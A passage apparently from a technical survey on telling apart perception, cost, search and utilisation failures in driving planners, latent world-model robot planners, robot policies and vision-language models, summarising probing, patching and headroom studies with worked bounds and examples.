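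Driving straight ahead makes up 73.9 per cent of the data, and continuing at the current speed is usually right there. The average can therefore hide situations in which perception helps. When Li and colleagues added a road-mapping task to their own simple camera-based planner, collisions fell from 2.25 to 0.78 per cent in turns but rose from 0.40 to 0.91 per cent on straight roads. The overall collision rate rose because turns make up only about 13 per cent of the test data.

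The result also depends on the measure. Cameras show some benefit when measured by road-edge crossings, which Li and colleagues introduced, since Ego-MLP crosses the edge almost twice as often as UniAD with both inputs. But a planner can also avoid crossings by hardly moving, as VAD did when its speed input was set to zero. Its crossing rate fell to 1.23 per cent, lower than that of any system in the table.

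The study shows that a good score on this benchmark was no evidence that a planner used its cameras. It doesn't show that driving is possible without them, because the speed and acceleration that Ego-MLP received came from a human driver who could see the road. If the driver was already slowing down for a pedestrian, the deceleration indicated a reason to brake.

A closed-loop test removes this hint, because the car's speed then results from the planner's own earlier decisions. Ego-MLP plans the same path for an empty road as for one blocked by a lorry if the car's motion and the command are the same, so the lorry would not cause it to start braking. In an open-loop test, it gets credit whenever the human driver has already started braking. But closed-loop tests use simulators, which, as Li and colleagues point out, still differ from real roads in their sensor data and in how other drivers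 behave.

### When the distance ignores what the encoder knows

Planners that search in an encoder's feature space, such as RoboJEPA, allow a closer look at where perception stops contributing. A widely studied one is DINO-WM, which adds a learned predictor to a frozen DINOv2. With ĥ(a) for the representation predicted at the end of a sequence of actions a, the cost is

c(a) = ‖ĥ(a) − h_goal‖²,

where h_goal is the representation of the goal image. The released version adds a small term for the robot's own position. To find a cheap sequence, the planner usually relies on the cross-entropy method, or CEM. It samples sequences at random, keeps the cheapest, samples new ones around them and repeats this many times.

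Let h(a) be the representation of the image that the robot would actually reach. The cost then has two parts:

c(a) = c_real(a) + ε(a), where c_real(a) = ‖h(a) − h_goal‖²

and ε(a) is the error due to the predictor. A plan can fail because c_real ranks real outcomes badly, even with perfect predictions. This is possible when the encoder contains everything the planner needs.

*Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) proves that a decoder can recover a task's state exactly from a representation in which that state contributes almost nothing to squared distances, as in the earlier example of the bolt's position and the room's brightness.

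*Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a planner with a frozen DINOv2 encoder. In Meta-World tasks, where a simulated arm moves objects, the patches showing the robot filled about half of the image but accounted for 72 to 79 per cent of the squared distance between the start and goal features. A linear readout could still locate the object from the same features.

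Sakib and colleagues then moved the arm and the object separately. In all nine object tasks, shifting only the robot's hand by 5 centimetres incurred a planning penalty 2.6 to 14 times as large as leaving only the object just short of its target. The penalty therefore strongly favours copying the arm's pose in the goal image and gives little weight to moving the object. To rule out errors by the predictor, they ran every candidate plan in the simulator and encoded the real final image. The planner still solved none of 72 episodes.

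With the same encoder and distance, the planner did much better when its target was an image from 20 steps further along a recorded demonstration, solving 65 of the 72 episodes. Over such a short stretch, copying the recorded arm pose tends to move the object as well. This test used a perfect simulator and a demonstration of each task, so its result is an upper limit for a practical planner.

In mazes, distance in feature space fails in another way. Sakib and colleagues took pairs of neighbouring positions and checked whether the one nearer to the goal by the true route was also nearer in feature space. This held for 85 to 98 per cent of pairs one move from the goal, depending on the representation, but for only 52 to 65 per cent six moves away, where guessing gives 50. Results were similar for DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP, V-JEPA 2, an encoder trained for planning and raw pixels. A better general-purpose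 encoder is therefore unlikely to solve the problem, since two places on opposite sides of a wall look alike.

### Replacing only the cost

If the information is present but the distance doesn't reflect it, changing only the planner's objective should help. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) tested this in TwoRoom, a simulated world where an agent must reach a goal in one of two rooms. The encoder was trained with its predictor and frozen before the test. A linear probe trained on 350 positions predicted 150 others with an R² of 0.99, but the distance between representations did not increase steadily with the true distance.

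Singh first repaired the cost by decoding both positions with the probe and using the distance between them, which had a correlation of 0.99 with the true distance. This requires labels of the relevant state to train the probe, so Singh also trained a cost without position labels, to predict how many steps apart two recorded images were. Its correlation with the true distance was 0.82, compared with 0.48 for the original cost.

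Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, went on to measure success. They froze both the predictor and I-JEPA, a pretrained image encoder, and trained a small adapter that changes the representations only when the planner calculates the cost. They first ran the planner from positions close to the goal, where the original distance works reasonably well as a cost. Later images on a successful route are usually closer to the goal than earlier ones, so they trained the adapter to give later images lower costs. They then repeated the process from starting positions further away.

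With the same starts, goals and search settings, the planner's success rate rose from 54 to 98 per cent in DotWall, where a ball has to pass through a doorway, and from 82 to 96 per cent in a simple maze. Most of the gain in DotWall came from goals in the other room, which the planner reached 24 times out of 25, up from 6.

This is clear evidence that the frozen features did not cause most of the original failures. But the adapter was trained on thousands of practice runs, so part of the improvement may come from learning where the doorway was, rather than from information already in h. When the researchers moved the wall and doorway, the adapted cost still ordered pairs of positions correctly 85.8 per cent of the time, against 71.9 per cent for the original. That suggests it uses at least some information about the layout from the image.

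### Search error and model error

Even a good cost can't help if the search never tries a good plan. Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, use this fact to divide failures into two kinds. Let M be the encoder, predictor and cost together, and F(M, P) the failure rate when planner P searches with M. The model error is the lowest failure rate that any allowed planner could achieve with the same M and the same computing budget. The rest of the released planner's failures are search error:

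F(M, P₀) = E_model + E_search.

Nobody can try every planner, but a single better one, P₁, already gives bounds:

E_model ≤ F(M, P₁) and E_search ≥ F(M, P₀) − F(M, P₁).

Yin and colleagues' better planner corrects a mismatch between the actions the original planner samples and those in the training data. The predictors in these models take actions in blocks of five. In the training data for Push-T, a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, the five actions in a block are usually similar, and 79 per cent of the variance lies in the block averages. The original CEM planner samples all five independently. The average of five independent values has only a fifth of the variance of a single value, so the samples mostly cancel out and the planner explores small movements. The better planner samples one action per block and repeats it five times.

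The experiments covered three models, all with a frozen DINOv2 encoder, on three tasks. Changing the search reduced the number of failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes. At least 55 per cent of the original failures were therefore search errors (38 per cent at the lower 95 per cent confidence limit), and model error caused failures in at most 5.1 per cent of episodes. On one navigation task, changing the search removed 11 of DINO-WM's 13 failures, whereas switching to a newer predictor removed 2. Comparing models by their success rates on these tasks may therefore measure the search more than the models.

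The model error of at most 5.1 per cent includes failures due to the encoder. A better encoder might help by more than that, because it could also prevent some search errors by giving the search a smoother cost function.

In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) diagnose each failure separately. They choose tasks with a known solution and calculate the planner's own cost for that solution. If this cost is lower than that of every plan the search tried, they attribute the failure to the search. Otherwise, a failed plan scored at least as well as a successful one, which they call a scoring failure.

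On the official Push-T episodes, 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures were search failures, while all 67 failures on short Meta-World tasks were scoring failures. To find the cause of the scoring failures, Jia and colleagues ran the plans and applied the same cost to the images that the robot actually reached. The cost separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.94 on those images, but only 0.54, about the same as guessing, on the predicted representations. The frozen encoder and the distance were good enough for these tasks, and the scoring failures came from the predictor.

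A wider search can make this worse. When a planner picks the best-scoring of N plans, it tends to pick one whose score is too good because of prediction error. If the plans are about equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the chosen plan's score is too good by about σ√(2 ln N), or roughly 4σ for the 9,000 plans that CEM evaluates in Push-T. With four times as many samples, DINO-WM went from solving 62 of 96 Push-T episodes to 70, but from 45 of 112 Meta-World tasks to 43.

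Jia and colleagues also stored the predictor's weights at progressively lower numerical precision in Push-T, while keeping the encoder, tasks and planner the same. Scoring failures made up 22 per cent of DINO-WM's failures at full precision and 91 per cent at four bits. The mix of failures can therefore change greatly while the encoder stays the same.

Jia and colleagues found that the cost works on real Meta-World images, whereas the planner of Sakib and colleagues solved none of its 72 episodes even with a perfect simulator. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the tasks differed. Jia and colleagues used goals that the robot could reach within a single plan, while Sakib and colleagues used whole tasks, in which the robot first had to reach the object and then move it. Jia and colleagues also counted a success only if both the hand and the object ended in the right place, and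 a distance dominated by the robot's arm is good at checking the hand. When two plans differed only in whether the hand was in place, the cost on real images ranked them correctly 99 per cent of the time.

The two methods also classify some failures differently, so an engineer shouldn't combine their percentages. If a planner chooses a plan that the predictor overrates, Jia and colleagues call this a scoring failure, but Yin and colleagues count it as search error if another planner could have avoided it with the same model.

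Zhang and Li used a control that separates errors in the predictor from errors in the distance. They ran the last set of candidates from a small search and measured how much worse the planner's top choice was than the best available, on a scale where 0 is the best candidate and 1 is a random one. For the planner JEPA-WM, which also uses a frozen DINOv2, the top choice scored 0.61 in a maze. When they replaced the predictions with encodings of the images actually reached, it scored 0.06, so nearly all of the problem lay in the predictor. In Push-T, the same replacement lowered the score only from 0.58 to 0.53, so even with a perfect predictor, the planner would have chosen poorly among the final candidates because of the distance.

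### Which parts of the image move the robot

Most robot policies have no explicit cost to examine, since the head maps the representation straight to movements. One can still test them by hiding parts of the image, as in the blank-image test for driving. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) blur a random set of regions, run the policy on the altered image and record the squared change in its action. They repeat this many times and score each region by the average change over the images in which it was blurred. They then calculate the share of the highest-scoring regions that show things irrelevant to the task, such as the wall behind the table. They report that this share predicts how well a policy performs in new environments.

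Each altered image hides several regions, so a region that has no effect still gets a score equal to the average change caused by the others, rather than 0. Only the differences between regions' scores are informative. The test also covers the entire path from the image to the movement, so if the wall has a large effect, the method doesn't show whether the encoder mixed information about the wall into other features or the head learned to rely on it. The method works the same way whether or not the encoder was frozen during training.

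### Replaying one task's activations in another scene

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) intervened later in the system to test whether a policy's internal activations represent a goal, such as "pick up the cup", or a movement to a particular place. They recorded the activations in π0.5's action module, which generates its movements, during a successful run of one task. They then gave the robot a different scene and instruction, and at every time step replaced the activations in layers 16 and 17 with the recorded ones.

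The robot followed the old trajectory in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes and completed the new task in only 2.6 per cent. If the activations represented a goal, it should have looked for the old object in the new scene. Replacing the activations with a random vector of the same size did not make the robot follow the old trajectory. These tests changed no weights and did not alter the vision encoder, so they don't depend on whether the encoder was frozen when the policy was fine-tuned.

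The result was weaker for some other policies, at 57.0 per cent for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1 per cent for SmolVLA. All these figures exclude time steps at which the movement was about equally similar to the old task's and the new one's. Such steps make up only 0.3 per cent of the total for π0.5 but 60 per cent for another policy, X-VLA, so X-VLA's score of 99.8 per cent covers 40 per cent of its time steps.

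Grant and colleagues repeated the test on a real robot arm controlled by π0.5. With the recorded activations, the arm carried out the old task in all 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. When they then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, even if nothing was there.

Without the intervention, the arm went to the object's new position, so π0.5's normal behaviour did depend on its camera images. The intervention left the current image very little opportunity to affect the output, because it overwrote layers 16 and 17, the last two of the action module's 18 layers (numbered from 0), at every position that generates a movement. The experiment shows that by the last layers, the activations specify a movement to a fixed place and no longer a goal that the robot could adapt to a new scene.

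Grant and colleagues suggest that this explains why such policies often fail when someone moves an object by a few centimetres. It may, but a policy could convert its goal into coordinates at the last layers and still calculate the right coordinates from each new image. Testing whether a policy does this would require moving objects and patching earlier layers, where information from the image can still change the plan.

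Their language tests give another example of information that is available but has little effect. A linear probe on the late layers identified the type of instruction with over 99 per cent accuracy in every policy that accepts language. Yet on a set of tasks in which the scene makes the goal obvious, the policy OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96 per cent of trials with no instruction. On tasks in which one scene allows several goals, it succeeded in 12 per cent of trials without an instruction, so how much it depends on the instruction varies with the scene.

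### An accurate reconstruction that stops the robot

Grant and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the policies' activations. To check whether the features captured what π0.5 needs, they replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the robot continue. One version of the autoencoder first averaged the activations over the 50 positions in a planned sequence of movements. Its reconstruction had an R² above 0.95, but the robot's success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent.

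Averaging caused the failure. The 50 positions correspond to successive moments, and the differences between them tell the arm when to approach the object, grip it and finish. Write the activation at position j as

h_j = m + d_j,

where m is the average over the 50 positions and the differences d_j add up to zero. An autoencoder that receives only m can reconstruct it perfectly without containing any information about d_j. If the same m then replaces the activation at every position, the policy no longer knows which moment it is planning for.

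Even an R² calculated on the individual positions could stay high despite this loss, because R² weights each coordinate by its variance, and the policy may depend most on one that varies little. Suppose one coordinate varies between scenes with a variance of 20, and another varies between positions with a variance of 1. A reconstruction that preserves the first and replaces the second with its average has an R² of 20/21, or about 0.952. If the second coordinate controls when the gripper closes, the robot will drop objects despite the high R².

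In a direct comparison, π0.5 succeeded in 81 per cent of trials with an autoencoder that processed each position separately, and in 3 per cent with the averaging version. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 80 and 7 per cent. But the choice made almost no difference to SmolVLA, and X-VLA did better with the averaging version, at 80 per cent against 51. An engineer therefore has to test an autoencoder by running the intended policy on its reconstructions, because neither reconstruction error nor success with another policy is a reliable guide.

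Adding the reconstruction error back, as Stevens and colleagues did for vision transformers, removed the collapse in OpenVLA-OFT, GR00T N1.5 and X-VLA. Adding the error back is a sensible way to test the effect of changing one feature. But if the engineer changes no feature, the corrected activation is identical to the original, so the robot's success is not evidence that the features contain what the policy needs.

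## Telling encoder failures from failures to use the encoder

A planner can fail even when its frozen encoder outputs everything it needs. So can the language model in a vision-language model, which reads the encoder's output through a projector. Suppose a vision-language model calls a red traffic light green. Its developer could train a better encoder or improve the language model, but can't tell from the wrong answer alone which would help.

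### Two failures behind one wrong answer

An error is a representation failure if the vectors lack the information needed for the right answer, and a utilisation failure if they contain it.

Suppose a language model replaces the toy car's colour head and answers questions about h = (a, b, c). A red obstacle stands in the road with its shadow, and the model says the obstacle isn't red. The encoder lost the colour if it output (1, 1, 0), but if it output (1, 1, 1), the language model received the colour and didn't use it. The user reads the same answer in both cases. Collecting more answers doesn't distinguish them, because a 30 per cent error rate could come entirely from representation failures, entirely from utilisation failures or from any mixture of the two.

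To tell encoder failures from failures to use the encoder, an analyst has to probe inside the model and make two choices. The first is how powerful the probe can be. With no limit, it could recover the information in almost every case, so nearly every error would count as a failure to use the encoder. The second is where to probe. If the projector discards the colour of a traffic light, a probe will find the colour in the encoder's output but not in the language model's image tokens.

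### Estimating how often the evidence is there

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura et al., 2026) estimates the share of utilisation failures in two models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Both are small and well behind the best models of late 2026. The study used about 6,000 photographs in which human annotators had marked objects and their attributes. For a named object, the model had to choose the colour from a list of 11, the material from a list of 15 or the shape from a list of 5. LLaVA was wrong 39.2 per cent of the time.

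Their probe, VELens, reads the image tokens inside the language model, not the encoder's output. At each layer, it applies the language model's own output matrix to an image token, which ranks every word in the vocabulary by how strongly the token supports it. For a yellow car, the token's score is

s = (competing colour words ranked below "yellow") / (all competing colour words).

If "yellow" outranks nine of ten other colours for a token, the token's score s is 0.9. The researchers average the scores of all tokens inside the car's marked region, and a logistic regression uses the averages from all layers to predict whether there is evidence for yellow. Another probe tests for evidence of the car. An error counts as a utilisation failure only if both results are positive. The best pair of probes distinguished present from absent attributes with an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

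Because VELens reads tokens that the language model has already processed, its results don't apply directly to the encoder. In both models, the image tokens come before the question and can't be influenced by it, so any information they hold about this particular car must come from the picture. If VELens really detects the car's colour, the encoder must have output it in some form. A negative result is less informative, since the projector or an early layer may have lost the colour, or kept it in a form that the output matrix can't read.

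The probe found the evidence in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen's.

### Bounds for an imperfect probe

A probe can miss evidence that is present and report evidence that isn't, so Veikherman and colleagues derive bounds on the true rate of utilisation failures. Let φ be 1 if the representation contains the evidence, and let M be 1 if the probe reports it. All probabilities below are over errors only, so the rate of utilisation failures is μ = P(φ = 1).

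The researchers edit each image in two ways that leave the right answer unchanged. One edit weakens the evidence about the object and the other strengthens it. M₋ is the probe's result on the weakened image and M₊ its result on the strengthened one. They then assume what they call probe dominance:

P(M = 1 | φ = 1) ≥ P(M₊ = 1) and P(M = 0 | φ = 0) ≥ P(M₋ = 0).

The first inequality means that when evidence is really present, the probe detects it at least as often as it reports evidence in the strengthened images. The second means that when evidence is really missing, the probe gives a negative result at least as often as it does for the weakened images.

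The lower bound follows in two steps. Negative results come either from errors with the evidence or from errors without it, so

P(M = 0) = μ P(M = 0 | φ = 1) + (1 − μ) P(M = 0 | φ = 0).

The first term can't be negative, and by assumption the second is at least (1 − μ) P(M₋ = 0). So P(M = 0) ≥ (1 − μ) P(M₋ = 0), which rearranges to the left side of the theorem. The same argument for positive results gives the right side:

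1 − P(M = 0)/P(M₋ = 0) ≤ μ ≤ P(M = 1)/P(M₊ = 1).

Suppose a model makes 100 errors and the probe is positive on 70 of them. When an engineer blurs the object, the probe is negative on 80 of the 100. When the engineer highlights the object, it is positive on 90. If the assumption holds, the share of errors that are utilisation failures is at least 1 − 30/80, or 62.5 per cent, and at most 70/90, or about 77.8 per cent.

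The researchers weakened the evidence by adding noise to the object and strengthened it by blurring everything else. The lower bounds were 77.5 per cent for LLaVA and 61.0 per cent for Qwen. The upper bound is much less useful, because blurring the surroundings raised the probe's detection rate on LLaVA's errors by only 2.3 percentage points.

The assumption is plausible, but it can fail when a probe guesses. A language model that recognises a banana may rank "yellow" highly even if the encoder has lost the banana's colour. Suppose the evidence is present in only 50 of the 100 errors, and the probe detects it in 48. In the other 50 the colour is lost, but the probe guesses it from the type of object 22 times, again giving 70 positive results. Blurring hides the type of object as well as its colour, so the probe could still be negative on 80 of the blurred images. The formula then gives a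 lower bound of 62.5 per cent, although the true rate is 50. The assumption fails because the probe is negative on only 28 of the 50 errors without evidence, or 56 per cent, instead of at least 80.

Guesses based on an object's usual color are probably rarer among errors than among answers in general, because a language model that has learned that bananas are usually yellow will tend to output "yellow" and be right. A control probe given only the object's name would measure how much guessing remains.

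Veikherman and colleagues also tested the diagnosis by increasing the model's attention to the object. At every layer, they multiplied the attention weights from the question's tokens to image tokens inside the object's region by about 7.4, then rescaled the weights to sum to 1. This corrected 25.2 per cent of the errors for which the probe had detected evidence and 12 per cent of the others. The difference supports the diagnosis, because directing attention to evidence should help more when the evidence is there. But about three quarters of the supposed utilisation failures remained. The probe had also missed evidence that the language model could use, unless the corrections in the other group were lucky guesses.

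### Charts, coloured blocks and blurred objects

Reading scatter plots is a good test because the right answers are exact. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) generated 768 plots with 1 to 16 points, giving each point in a plot a different combination of shape and colour. They gave LLaMA-3.2, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 simple tasks such as counting the points or locating the red square. All three models always counted correctly when a plot had one point and never did when it had 16. LLaMA-3.2's accuracy at listing every point's coordinates fell from 91 per cent on the simplest plots to 20 per cent on the fullest.

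Linear probes on each model's vision encoder recovered the positions with 100 per cent accuracy on held-out images, including those with coordinate combinations absent from the probes' training data. Accuracy was lower inside the language models, dropping sharply in LLaVA-OneVision but staying fairly high in InternVL3, which was also the best at listing coordinates. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty lies in the handoff from the encoder to the language model. A probe like VELens, which reads only the language model's image tokens, could classify some of these errors as representation failures even though the encoder's output contained the positions.

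However, the language model's task is harder than the probes' task. The researchers trained a separate probe for each of the 16 kinds of point, so predicting the position of a red square, for example, didn't require identifying which point a question was about. The positions are available in the encoder's output, but the probes don't show that a language model could easily learn to find the right one.

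Retraining the language model itself is a more direct test. In October 2026, researchers showed Qwen3.5-27B two views of three-dimensional objects built from 10 to 15 coloured blocks and asked for the number of blocks of each colour. The model got every count right for 3.0 per cent of the objects, whereas people did so 93.3 per cent of the time. Probes trained on averaged encoder features from 100 objects recovered all the counts for at most 3.5 per cent of objects with any of the 14 encoders tested. On their own, these results would have led an engineer to blame the encoders.

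A probe that could attend to individual patches, trained on 800 other objects, recovered all the counts for 65.0 per cent of objects from the vectors that enter the language model. The different readout and the additional training data may both have contributed to the improvement. Fine-tuning the language model on the same 800 objects, with the encoder and projector frozen, raised its accuracy from 3.0 to 68.6 per cent. Nothing upstream of the language model had changed, so most of the original errors were failures to use information that the model could use after this training.

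Another kind of evidence comes from models that ignore changes in the image. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of an image that a question was about and measured how much the probabilities of the model's next word changed:

VSI = D_KL( f(· | x, q) ‖ f(· | x_σ, q) ),

where x is the image, x_σ the blurred image and q the question. Across six models and three benchmarks, between 40 and 97 per cent of samples had a value below 0.05, meaning that the blur had almost no effect. On 83 such samples, a linear probe on each model's own encoder distinguished blurred from clean images with 72 to 79 per cent accuracy, but the most likely next word changed in only 2 to 11 per cent of cases.

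The blur result is weaker evidence of a failure to use the encoder than the chart and block studies, because the probe detects the blur, not the answer. A blurred bus is still recognisable, so a model that gives the same answer for both images may be right both times. Zhang also chose the 83 samples because the blur had hardly affected Qwen3-VL, so a low figure is unsurprising for that model at least.

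Zhang subtracts the rate of changed answers from the probe's accuracy and reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71. But a probe at chance would score 0.5, so an encoder that retained no information about the blur would still show a gap of about 0.4 to 0.5.

### Studies that blame perception

Several studies seem to reach the opposite conclusion. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined puzzles that many researchers treat as tests of reasoning, in which the solver infers a rule from a few images and applies it to a new one. Wang and colleagues suspected that the models were misreading the images, so they first had the model describe each image separately, which prevented it from comparing them at that stage. The model then received both the images and its descriptions and solved the puzzle.

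| Puzzles | Model | Solved from images alone | Solved with its own descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |

LLaVA-1.5's score on ACRE rose further, to 82.5 per cent, when it was given descriptions written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 93.0 per cent on the same puzzles from the images alone, so most of the difference between the two models disappeared with these descriptions.

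Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning for a sample of failures and attributed each failure to the earliest mistake. When the models had only the images, the earliest mistake was misreading an image in 39 of 44 failures on Mini-ARC and 32 of 38 on each of the other two sets. This method favours perception as the explanation because perception comes before reasoning. A failure that starts with a misread image counts only as a perception failure, even if the model would also have inferred the wrong rule from a correct reading.

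More recent models show a similar pattern. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, 316 of which include an image. A language model judge labelled the main cause of each wrong answer, given the response, the question, the reference answer and any image. It attributed 73 per cent of wrong answers to visual perception, including 31 per cent to misjudged positions, directions or paths and 23 per cent to miscounted objects. A second model chose the same cause in 84 per cent of cases and attributed 72 per cent of wrong answers to perception. No human annotators checked the labels.

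The 73 per cent depends on the mix of questions, which the researchers had selected partly because some model had failed on them. It also depends on the definition of perception. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) sorted 8,573 failures on questions about what a scene implies, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. They attributed 53 per cent to perception, 41 per cent to wrong inferences about things the image doesn't show, such as hidden objects or people's motives, and 5 per cent to reasoning. Counting those inferences as reasoning would raise reasoning's share to 46 per cent.

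### Why a perception error can be a utilisation failure

These findings are compatible with a high rate of utilisation failures, because the labels describe what a model wrote and not what its encoder output. Suppose a user shows a model a red traffic light and asks whether a car may drive on. The model says yes. A judge who reads the explanation can tell whether the model called the light green, but not why:

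| What went wrong | Label from the written answer | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder discarded the colour | Perception | Representation |
| The projector discarded the colour | Perception | Utilisation of the encoder's output |
| The language model received the colour but wrote "green" | Perception | Utilisation |
| The language model wrote "red" but concluded that the car may go | Reasoning | Utilisation |

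A second judge who reads the same response has the same limitation. Agreement between judges shows that they apply the categories consistently, not that the encoder caused the error.

The puzzle results contain evidence of utilisation failures. In the table of puzzle scores, the same model with the same encoder wrote the descriptions and solved the puzzles. If the encoder received each image at the same resolution in both conditions, it output the same vectors, so the descriptions must have made information already in those vectors easier for the language model to use. The gains amount to 13 per cent of the original failures on Mini-ARC, 29 per cent on Bongard-LOGO and 16 per cent on ACRE. Apart from lucky guesses, at least these shares were utilisation failures. The remaining failures could be of either type, because a model may also fail to describe something that its encoder has captured.

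Inconsistent answers to the same question are another clue. Kelly and colleagues gave each model every question six times. Their strictest score requires a model to answer four related questions correctly four times each. On average, about half of the shortfall in this score came from questions that a model answered correctly on some tries and wrongly on others. A frozen encoder normally gives the same output for the same image, so if the correct answers weren't guesses, the information was also there on the failed tries. But if the encoder's output only narrows a count down to four or five, the language model may alternate between the two, and the inconsistency would then partly reflect an encoder failure.

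The small effect of extra reasoning on vision questions fits either explanation. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score on the strictest measure fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3.1 on vision questions. More reasoning can't restore information that the encoder has discarded. It may also do little if the language model never learned to read a certain kind of information from its image tokens, as with the coloured blocks before fine-tuning.

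### Repairing perception or reasoning

Researchers can improve one part of the process and count how many errors disappear, instead of labelling the errors. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this with PARA in *Perception or Reasoning?*. They start from the questions a target model gets wrong and use two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna, as references.

To improve perception, a reference model describes the image without seeing the question, and the target answers with the help of this description. To improve reasoning, the target describes the image without seeing the question, and a reference model answers from that description alone. A question counts as recovered by better reasoning only if the reference model can also answer it from the original image. If P and R are the sets of errors that the two repairs recover, then

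perceptual headroom = |P| / n and reasoning headroom = |R| / n.

The reasoning repair is informative only if the target's description preserves what the target can perceive. To check this, the researchers compared each target's accuracy from the image with its accuracy from its own description. Using the description lowered accuracy by an average of 0.1 to 3.4 percentage points across the four models.

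Across 17 benchmarks, the results depended on both the model and the task. On MME, a general test of vision-language models, two Qwen models had more reasoning headroom than perceptual headroom, Gemma-3-27B had much more perceptual headroom, and Llama-4-Scout had about the same amount of each. On MathVista, a common test of mathematical reasoning, all four models had more perceptual headroom. Reinforcement learning also tended to help less on benchmarks where a model had more perceptual headroom, so the measure seems useful in practice.

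Perceptual headroom, though, includes failures to use the encoder's output as well as representation failures. A good description can correct an error by supplying a colour that the encoder discarded, or by putting into words a colour that the language model received but failed to use. A company that sees high perceptual headroom and buys a better encoder may therefore gain very little.

The comparison also favours perception. The target gets four chances to recover an error, because the researchers try each reference model's description with and without the image and count any success, while the reasoning repair gets two. In the extreme case where every try is an independent guess among four options, four tries would recover 68 per cent of the errors (1 − 0.75⁴) and two would recover 44 per cent, even before the additional check on the reference model.

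Even an accurate text description can be a poor substitute for an image. Giving LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision the true coordinates of every point improved their answers to most of the simple chart questions. But Tartaglini and colleagues found that the coordinates worsened answers about overall patterns in 16 to 128 points, such as whether two variables were strongly correlated. A long list of numbers poses a different reasoning problem from a picture, so the lower scores don't show that the models had perceived the plots correctly.

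*What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) treats perception and reasoning more symmetrically by supplying the correct result of each. A model sees one example of an unfamiliar concept and a few counterexamples, then decides whether a new image shows the concept. In the synthetic version, a single attribute defines the concept, such as an animal's shape, texture or pattern. The researchers compared the model's accuracy (0.5 by chance) when it used its own list of each image's attributes, the correct list, or the correct rule. The perception gap is the improvement from the model's own list to the correct list, and the reasoning gap is the further improvement when the model receives the rule.

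| Model | Own attributes | Correct attributes | Correct rule | Perception gap | Reasoning gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.681 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.278 | 0.041 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.714 | 0.777 | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.223 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.450 | 0.460 | 0.976 | 0.011 | 0.516 |

The two larger models score similarly with their own attributes but need different improvements. InternVL3.5-38B can infer almost every rule once it has the right attributes, while Qwen3-VL-32B often can't.

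The perception gap measures how much a model's score improves when it is given the correct attributes but still has to infer the rule itself. A gap near zero doesn't necessarily mean that the model perceives the images well. The smallest model's gap is close to zero because it scores no better than guessing even with the correct attributes.

### Why recoverable errors have no unique cause

Yang and colleagues point out that P and R can overlap, so their measures don't divide the errors into separate causes. Suppose the target describes a picture of a clock as having the hour hand between three and four and the minute hand on the six. A stronger reasoner can work out the time from this description. A stronger describer might write "half past three", and the target would then answer correctly too. Either change alone fixes the error, just as either shape or shadow alone makes the toy car brake.

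Other errors need both repairs. If a model misreads the heights of two bars in a chart and also can't calculate a percentage, correcting only one of these problems leaves the answer wrong. Suppose that 100 errors divide as follows:

| What recovers the error | Errors |
|---|---|
| Only a better description | 30 |
| Only a stronger reasoner | 20 |
| Either | 30 |
| Both together, but neither alone | 10 |
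| Nothing that was tried | 10 |

Perceptual headroom is 60 per cent and reasoning headroom is 50 per cent. They add up to more than 100 per cent because some errors can be fixed by either a better description or better reasoning. A better description is enough to fix 60 of the 100 errors, but only 40 require one, including 30 that nothing else fixes and 10 that also need better reasoning. The counts of 60 and 40 are both correct, but they don't measure the share of errors that perception caused.

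The value of one repair therefore depends on whether the other has already been made. If the company improves perception first, it fixes 60 errors. If it replaces the reasoner first, it fixes 50, and improving perception then fixes only 40 more.

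## Tracing a failure through a pipeline of modules

When a self-driving car crashes in a test, its developers want to know which part of the software to repair. The faulty part is easier to find in many driving systems than in a vision-language model, because separate modules exchange readable messages, such as a list of objects with their positions and speeds. An engineer can correct one of these messages and check whether the car still crashes.

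The full procedure has five steps:

1. Log every message that passes between modules, with its time.
2. Reproduce the failure in a simulator.
3. Replace one module's output with an idealised substitute, meaning the correct output, usually taken from the simulator.
4. Rerun the whole drive.
5. Do the same for the other modules, then for combinations of modules.

Editing the log is no substitute for the rerun, because a car that brakes earlier gets different camera images from then on. A single safe rerun may also be luck. If the unmodified car crashes in eight of ten reruns, a replacement that has no effect would still be followed by a safe run about 20 per cent of the time.

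### Testing a planner without an ideal planner

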